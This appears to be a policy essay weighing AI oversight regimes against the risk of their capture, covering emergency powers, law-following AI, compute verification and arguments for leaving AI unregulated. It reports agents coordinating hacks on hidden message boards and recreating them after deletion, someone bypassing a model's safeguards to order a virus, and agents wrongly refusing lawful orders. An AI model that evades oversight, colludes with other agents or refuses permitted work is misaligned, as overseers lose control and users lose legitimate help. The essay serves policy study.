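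The timing makes this riskier, because the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, while most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would hold the Act's strongest power before most of the system around it existed. Hashim and colleagues object that AI is moving too fast for an 18-month wait. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the power as "targeted emergency authority" for a "serious and immediate danger", and the sponsors are still asking for comments on the text.

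The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for leading models. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Keeping those laws in place is a modest protection against capture, because a president who took over the federal agency still couldn't cancel the reports that companies owe to California. The drawback is that states could also pass bad laws.

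### Limits on the government's own AI

An agency that regulates companies may do nothing about a government that misuses AI itself. The July FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so limits on surveillance and weapons have to come from other laws. In June 2026 Senator Schiff introduced a bill that would set rules for the Defense Department's use of AI in weapons and surveillance systems, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. Such a law reduces some officials' power without giving others control over AI companies.

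But such laws can be hard to pass, and the government has to enforce them against itself. In April 2024 the House voted to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed the bill.

Contracts can fill part of the gap. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, the OpenAI researcher says that the company's agreement with the Pentagon rules out domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of data from commercial sellers, and lets OpenAI build in its own safeguards. The researcher argues that they don't have to be perfect, because mass surveillance takes a huge number of requests. If a filter caught only one forbidden request in a hundred, a programme that made a million of them would set off 10,000 alarms. But the alarms would go to a supplier working on classified systems, where abuse is much harder for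 outsiders to detect. The government could also switch to an open-weight model, which no supplier would monitor.

Engineers could build some limits into the technology. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of technical safeguard against state surveillance, mainly because laws and courts have often failed, even in democracies. The Netherlands, for example, used a secret system called SyRI to score people for the risk of welfare fraud, and a Dutch court did not stop it until 2020.

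One safeguard, differential privacy, adds random noise to data so that an agency can use it while protecting people's privacy. Suppose a city wants to know how many people attended a demonstration, and every phone tosses a virtual coin before answering. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it tosses again to pick yes or no at random. If 10% of people attended, about 30% of the phones will send a yes, and the city can calculate the 10% from that. But only a quarter of the people whose phones sent a yes were there, so a yes is poor evidence against anyone. Barez and colleagues admit that the noise makes models less accurate, and that differential privacy doesn't protect people from a government that orders them to install cameras.

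One proposal is for AI systems to come with explanations that a court can check. A welfare agency might have to prove, for instance, that a claimant's ethnicity could change a fraud score by no more than a fixed amount. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for large models, and a dishonest agency could reveal only the flattering part of an explanation.

The remaining safeguards are tools for citizens, such as software that alters a photograph so that facial recognition fails. These don't need the government's cooperation, which is a great advantage under an authoritarian regime. But a new recognition model can defeat them, and the regime can ban them. Barez and colleagues reply that even partly effective tools make repression harder, as encrypted email and the anonymous browser Tor have done.

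### AI that refuses unlawful orders

When a government replaces clerks and soldiers with AI, it may lose people who would have refused to break the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, especially agents that work for governments. A legislature could require this of any agent the government buys, and inspectors could test an agent by sending it fake orders to open fire on a crowd or delete election results.

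The rules for soldiers are a partial model for AI. American soldiers must obey lawful orders and are expected to refuse obviously illegal ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. A similar rule for AI would require it to refuse the most blatant steps in a coup. It wouldn't stop politically motivated tax audits, in which each order looks lawful on its own. Detecting those takes a separate auditor, human or AI, who can see all the files.

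Somebody still has to decide which orders the AI systems refuse. If the president's office decides, there is no check on the president. If the developer decides, a company's executives get a say in how the army operates. A legislature can write the rule, but laws are often unclear, and a system has to interpret them when it receives an order.

One way to reduce the problem is to have government AI agents stop carrying out an order once a court suspends it. Judges could then stop the agents but not command them, so a corrupt judge could cause chaos but would struggle to take over the country. In the earlier story of an automated coup, such agents would have stopped obeying the president when the constitutional court ruled. This protection would work only if the agents could recognise a genuine ruling and whoever maintains their software left the rule in place.

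AI agents can also refuse lawful orders by mistake. If they handled 50 million lawful orders a year and wrongly refused one in 10,000, they would refuse 5,000. A wrongful refusal is a nuisance in a tax office but might be fatal in air defence, so agents should usually refer doubtful orders to a human official outside the chain of command. After the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a company that openly trains its model to refuse military tasks could be excluded as a supply chain risk. Congress would have to change that before it could expect suppliers to build systems that refuse orders.

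### Checking compute without seeing the work

Inspectors who can read a company's code and data can also steal them or look for political content. Verification should therefore answer a narrow question, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, and reveal as little else as possible.

Counting chips already achieves part of this. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of a few years ago, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 40% of its maximum speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. A regulator who knows where the large clusters are therefore knows who could attempt such a run. No complete register of chips exists, but the European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report runs above 10^26 operations,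 but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A location check can show whether a chip has left the country where its buyer said it would stay. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the signal travels from a server in Singapore to the chip and back within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away, so it isn't in China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, since the network may just be busy. The method works with existing technology, and in December 2025 Nvidia described optional software that would let data-centre owners monitor their chips, including where they are. Governments do not yet require such checks worldwide.

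It is harder to prove that a training run stayed within agreed limits. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if the weights did, but doesn't reveal them.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask which run each belongs to. They check the answer by having a small part of the run repeated on a machine that both sides trust.

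The inspectors don't need to check many chips. If a company had a million and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10,000. Some AI chips on sale can already sign a statement about the software they are running, but the full scheme is still being researched.

The developer could avoid showing anyone the training records by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove that they had carried out a single training step correctly on a network with 10 million parameters. Leading models have thousands of times as many parameters and are trained over very many steps. Barez and colleagues want similar proofs for each use of a government's AI, so that outsiders could check, without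 seeing private files, whether an agency had followed the rules. They list this among the unsolved problems.

All of these methods rely on cryptography, which can fail. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 the National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineers would need a way to replace the signature scheme on chips that customers had already installed.

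That need for updates also increases the risk that attackers will exploit the controls. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because these would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that let the government decode messages and in which researchers found security flaws. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, since Chinese officials had just questioned it about possible back doors in the chips it sold in China.

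Remote control of chips is the oversight power that a tyrant would most want to take over. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. Whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival country's data centres or an opposition newspaper's AI. A chip can report its location without having an off switch, but a later software update might add one. Requiring signatures from, say, three of five independent bodies for every update would make that harder, though it would also slow down urgent security repairs.

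### What the limits cost

Some safeguards barely reduce a regulator's ability to prevent disaster. A regulator can still inspect data centres if the law bans the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance and requires every emergency order to be sent to Congress.

Other safeguards against seizure can weaken oversight a good deal. When Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) complained that it arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that other safety advocates were furious and that the company promised to revise the bill. Requiring a judge's approval is a strong protection against a vindictive official, but it takes time, and the delay matters more for some releases than for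 others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can usually switch it off a week later, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A law could therefore let officials delay the release of weights for a few days on their own authority, and require a judge's approval first in most other cases.

Narrow triggers cover only the dangers that legislators thought of. The SAFE AI Act's vaguer standard could cover unforeseen dangers, but it could also cover a model that embarrasses the president.

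The burden of proof also matters, because tests cannot yet reliably show whether an advanced model is dangerous. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to justify an order, so a company will often win when the evidence is unclear, even if its model is dangerous. Under a licensing law, the company has to win approval, so unclear evidence will keep some harmless models off the market and give a dishonest regulator an excuse to refuse others. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error. Until they exist, putting the burden of proof on the regulator makes its power harder to abuse but also makes it more likely that the regulator will fail to stop a dangerous model.

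## Would leaving AI unregulated protect freedom better?

Nobody has designed an oversight regime that can't be seized, and some people conclude that it's safer not to build one. They would rather have many companies developing advanced AI, and open-weight models that anyone can run, so that a would-be tyrant has no single agency or company to take over. Almost all of them still want some rules. Most would punish harmful uses of AI and fund better defences, but they don't want officials deciding who may train or release a model.

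### How licences could help large companies

Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is an early version of this case. It responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI or Google.

Howard argues that an AI model, like a computer or a pen, has too many uses for anyone to guarantee that it is safe. A regulator that demanded such a guarantee would have to keep the model away from the public, who could use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company that built it would still have the full model. They could retrain it for any purpose and use it to build a better one, so the gap between them and everyone else would grow. Criminals who stole a copy would have the same advantage. He thinks a licensing board would be "potentially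 the most powerful group in the world", and he expects people who crave power to seek jobs in the departments that make such decisions.

Licences can also favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose the tests and paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 50% for one that earns $40 million. The larger company can also afford to lobby over the details and hire former regulators.

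Legislators can limit this effect by exempting small developers. SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, or over $10 million to adapt from an existing model. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disagreed with critics who called the bill a threat to open-source AI, since even Meta's open-weight Llama 3 probably fell below the threshold. He was concerned that a threshold that exempts small companies could also miss powerful models, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million.

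Not all large companies act as if regulation would protect them. Meta has created four political action committees to fight state AI rules and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026). But Meta is trying to catch up with the leading AI companies, and a rule could protect those companies while hurting Meta.

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. For instance, a company that connected AI to a chemical laboratory would have to disclose this and might have to pass a safety check. He would also rather secure dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, than restrict the world's computers.

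Two of Howard's predictions now look doubtful. He thought limits on training would require surveillance of personal computers, because gamers could train a large model together over the internet. Scott Alexander replies to this kind of worry in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He writes that the largest training run done this way has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and that by one estimate a full-sized run would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Howard also wrote "We have time", citing a forecast that gave AI able to transform the economy less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. Three years later, Meta's chief executive expected people to be using superintelligence within a few years.

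### Defence and resilience

Buterin does not think spreading AI widely is enough to protect freedom. If attacking is easier than defending, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone offering to protect them and then staying in power permanently. He therefore wants to speed up inventions that help defenders, a policy he calls defensive acceleration.

He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of sewage and social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. People carry pocket air testers, which have received a software update to detect the new virus, and most buildings filter their air. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. That is enough to make the disease die out within two months without giving any government new powers.

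Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Nonproliferation can fail all at once. If somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a country that relied on restricting access has no other protection. And if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

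Kapoor and Narayanan's best example of resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) is computer security. For years, free programs called fuzzers have been far better than people at finding flaws in software. Attackers could use them too, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early years of the internet were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They also expect AI to put hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk, since many have weak defences. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

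The call for better defences is the strongest part of the case against an oversight regime, because such defences reduce the danger without giving anyone control over AI. But governments have been bad at building them. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while restricting a few companies may take only an order from the president. They concede in their earlier essay that some measures they favour, including open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control.

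Mark Zuckerberg goes further in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), arguing that people will be safest if everybody has superintelligence. As an example, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today.

The trial example works because each side can answer the other. If a thousand people can make a lethal virus, the 999 who don't want to cannot stop the one who does. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that Zuckerberg never explains how to handle a disaster that people can't learn from and fix afterwards. Zuckerberg does suggest controlling the physical materials for such weapons, and changing course if harmful examples emerge, though in a pandemic changing course then could be too late.

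Buterin takes this difficulty more seriously. The criticism he found most convincing was that good defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might arrive in about six years. His first answer is to make people liable for the harm their AI does. He would consider extending this liability to the owners of any equipment an AI hacks on its way to causing a catastrophe, so everybody has a reason to secure their computers.

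If that wasn't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit every week. The same permit would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't shut down one country or one newspaper and leave the rest running. This largely answers the worry that whoever licenses chips could use that power to punish opponents. It would also prevent governments from quietly exempting their armies, which Buterin thinks are most likely to cause an AI disaster. But any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Buterin, a leading advocate of decentralisation, would therefore support an emergency power greater than any in the bills before Congress.

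### Would power stay dispersed?

Without oversight, a few people might end up controlling AI anyway. The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one* (2026) that if one company controlled a superintelligence, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies did, their heads would be like warlords. He expects governments to try to seize the technology before either happens, because a state can't function if a private group can defeat its army.

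Patel is less worried, because he expects competition to stop any company from getting that far ahead, but Zuckerberg admits that competition might fail to do so. A system that improves itself could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity. It might then outweigh all other AI combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will reach this point together, or that they will keep the balance by reserving most of their compute for their users. But he also says that any company that doesn't devote a lot of compute to self-improvement will fall behind. Competition would therefore push companies to reserve less compute for their users.

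Companies can also restrict access to AI without any law. Konwinski (2026) warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an institution controlling access to the most advanced technology can begin to see itself as "governor of it". He blames the incentives of a few organisations.

Governments have intervened in AI even without an AI regulator. Alexander notes that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable in 2026, fearing that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and lifted the ban after the company promised more safeguards. Earlier that year, in January, new rules required chipmakers to check who their customers were and how securely their customers' customers kept the chips. The realistic alternative to an oversight law may therefore be a series of improvised orders, with fewer hearings and appeals than a law could require.

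Alexander's post defends Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would track AI chips and jointly limit how fast AI improves. Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander calls a real loss of freedom. In return, companies would have to publish their research methods, so that others with enough compute could build equally good models. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. An oversight regime can therefore try to spread power as well as limit AI. Alexander worries, though, that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban without requiring companies to publish.

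Another drawback of open-weight models, for people who fear the state, is that the state can run them too. Patel concedes that "the situation is even easier" for a government with such models than for one that can only pressure three leading companies. Zuckerberg would give the government engineers and unfinished versions of new models before their public release. He wants officials to use this head start to repair weak computer systems, but it would also make the state stronger than its citizens. Open-weight models protect people from censorship by a company or regulator, but protecting them from surveillance still requires the laws Patel wants, which would limit the government's own use of AI.

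### Emergency powers after a disaster

A country with no rules on AI may accept very harsh ones after an AI disaster. Noah Smith thinks an attack using AI is extremely likely, because people eventually use every technology for destruction. He imagines a teenager, angry about a rejection, who bypasses a model's safeguards and has it order a lethal virus from a laboratory. He expects the public to recognise the danger only after such an attack, as happened with hijacked airliners after 11 September 2001.

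The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The act included a power that officials later used to justify collecting phone records in bulk. Congress had given that power an expiry date, but renewed it repeatedly. Legislators who are frightened and in a hurry have little time to consider how a later government might use the laws they write.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear the same sequence, although they oppose licensing. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who haven't caused any, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They expect governments that don't invest in resilience to be forced into such measures. They also mention that terrorism after the invention of dynamite helped expand government surveillance.

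Panic can also subside, as it did after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the bombing by proposing to make it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

The danger of emergency powers is a reason to pass a narrow law in advance, with court oversight and time limits. It is a weaker reason to create a powerful agency, because a frightened legislature could give that agency more power after a disaster.

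### If nobody can control the AI

Almost all arguments for wide access assume that AI will do what its users want. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that it won't. They expect sufficiently intelligent systems to develop goals that conflict with people's, and to win easily if they fight humanity. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban*, an online supplement to the book, they say nobody is close to being able to harness a superintelligence, so countries competing to build one are in "a race to suicide".

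If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that neither a dictator nor a free citizen would control superintelligence, sharing it widely can't protect anyone's freedom. But the people enforcing a ban would have great power. Yudkowsky and Soares want strict monitoring, and would accept military action, or even war, against a country determined to break the ban. Their ban could lead to tyranny, but they think humanity would soon die out without it.

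Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of disaster is by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They argue that a system that dangerously misunderstood instructions would fail at some minor job long before anyone gave it an important one. They call deception "a mere engineering problem" and think developers can use AI to help detect it.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents counts somewhat against them. Platformer reported that the agents had coordinated their hacking on secret message boards and made new boards when OpenAI found and deleted the old ones. So a company can discover that its AI is misbehaving and still struggle to stop it, though the incident doesn't show that a superintelligence would be impossible to control.

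A possibility between these two views is that people can control advanced AI, but only if they are very careful. In that case, having many developers would add to the danger. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of losing control of a system that nobody else can then stop. The chance that at least one does so is about 4% with two developers and about 18% with ten. Zuckerberg would answer that the other nine developers' systems could contain the one that went wrong. That might work if the systems were about equally strong, but probably not if the uncontrolled one was improving itself.

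### Comparing the risks

A simple sum shows which of these disagreements matter most. Let *k* be how bad lasting tyranny is compared with a catastrophe, so that *k* = 2 means twice as bad. An oversight regime is worth having if:

fall in the risk of catastrophe > *k* × rise in the risk of lasting tyranny

Suppose that an oversight regime would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 3% to 6%. The 10% is based on Scher and colleagues, who report that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around that level. The other numbers are invented. Caplan's 5% estimate for a totalitarian world government can't replace the tyranny figures, because it covers a thousand years. The regime would lower the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by three, so the break-even value of *k* is 5 ÷ 3, or about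 1.7. On these numbers, anyone who thinks lasting tyranny is less than 1.7 times as bad as the catastrophe should want the regime.

The 6% depends on who ends up holding the regime:

- a 20% chance of an authoritarian holder, with a 20% risk of lasting tyranny, contributes 4 percentage points
- an 80% chance of a democratic holder, with a 2.5% risk, contributes 2 percentage points.

Two thirds of the danger therefore comes from a holder with only a one in five chance of being in charge. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The regime halves the risk of catastrophe in every row but one.

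| Assumption | Risk of catastrophe without and with the regime | Risk of lasting tyranny without and with the regime | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% → 5% | 3% → 6% | 1.7 |
| Catastrophe is unlikely | 1% → 0.5% | 3% → 6% | 0.17 |
| Catastrophe is very likely | 50% → 25% | 3% → 6% | 8.3 |
| The regime hardly works | 10% → 9% | 3% → 6% | 0.33 |
| An authoritarian holder is half as likely | 10% → 5% | 3% → 4.25% | 4 |
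| A democratic holder is twice as dangerous | 10% → 5% | 3% → 8% | 1 |
| Power concentrates just as much without the regime | 10% → 5% | 6% → 6% | none: worth having at any *k* |
| AI attacks lead to emergency powers | 10% → 5% | 5% → 7% | 2.5 |
| Better defences are already in place | 7% → 3.5% | 3% → 6% | 1.2 |

In the row on emergency powers, the assumed chance of a serious but survivable attack is 20% without the regime and 10% with it. Such an attack is assumed to raise the risk of tyranny by ten percentage points, so the possibility of one adds two points to the risk without the regime and one point with it.

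If the catastrophe is human extinction, *k* depends on how good or bad life under a lasting tyranny would be. Suppose a good future has the value 1, extinction 0 and a future under tyranny *t*. Then *k* = 1 − *t*, so *k* is below 1 for someone who thinks such lives would still be worth living. For *k* to reach 1.7, *t* would have to be −0.7, which means that the tyranny would be 70% as bad as a good future is good. Barnett considers an AI catastrophe worse than a global police state, which puts *k* below 1. 80,000 Hours describes permanent totalitarianism as at least as bad as extinction, which implies a *k* of 1 or more.

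Lasting tyranny could easily be ten times as bad as a catastrophe from which civilisation would recover, such as an attack that kills a million people. Cutting the risk of such an attack by five percentage points would then justify adding at most half a percentage point to the risk of tyranny. A regime powerful enough to halt all AI development is therefore much easier to defend as protection against extinction than against terrorism.

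People whose *k* is between about 0.5 and 2 disagree most about how likely catastrophe is. Raising that probability from 1% to 50% raises the break-even *k* fiftyfold, while doubling the danger from a democratic holder lowers it by less than half. It also matters a lot whether the control regime would work and whether power would concentrate without it. Two people who agree about how bad tyranny is can still reach opposite conclusions because they disagree on these questions.

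Narayanan and Kapoor reject this whole method. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also object that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and *k* doesn't include that wrong. They are right that the sum can't determine what a government should do. But a government that leaves AI unregulated is also relying on a guess, either that catastrophe is unlikely or that regulation wouldn't prevent it.

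They would prefer policies that help whichever guess is right, such as screening DNA orders and protecting whistleblowers. These policies reduce the risk of catastrophe while adding little or nothing to the risk of tyranny, so they are worth having at almost any value of *k*. They also make an oversight regime harder to justify, because there is less danger for it to remove. In the table, defences that cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 7% lower the break-even *k* from 1.7 to 1.2. Opponents of regulation can use that result only if a government pays for the defences.
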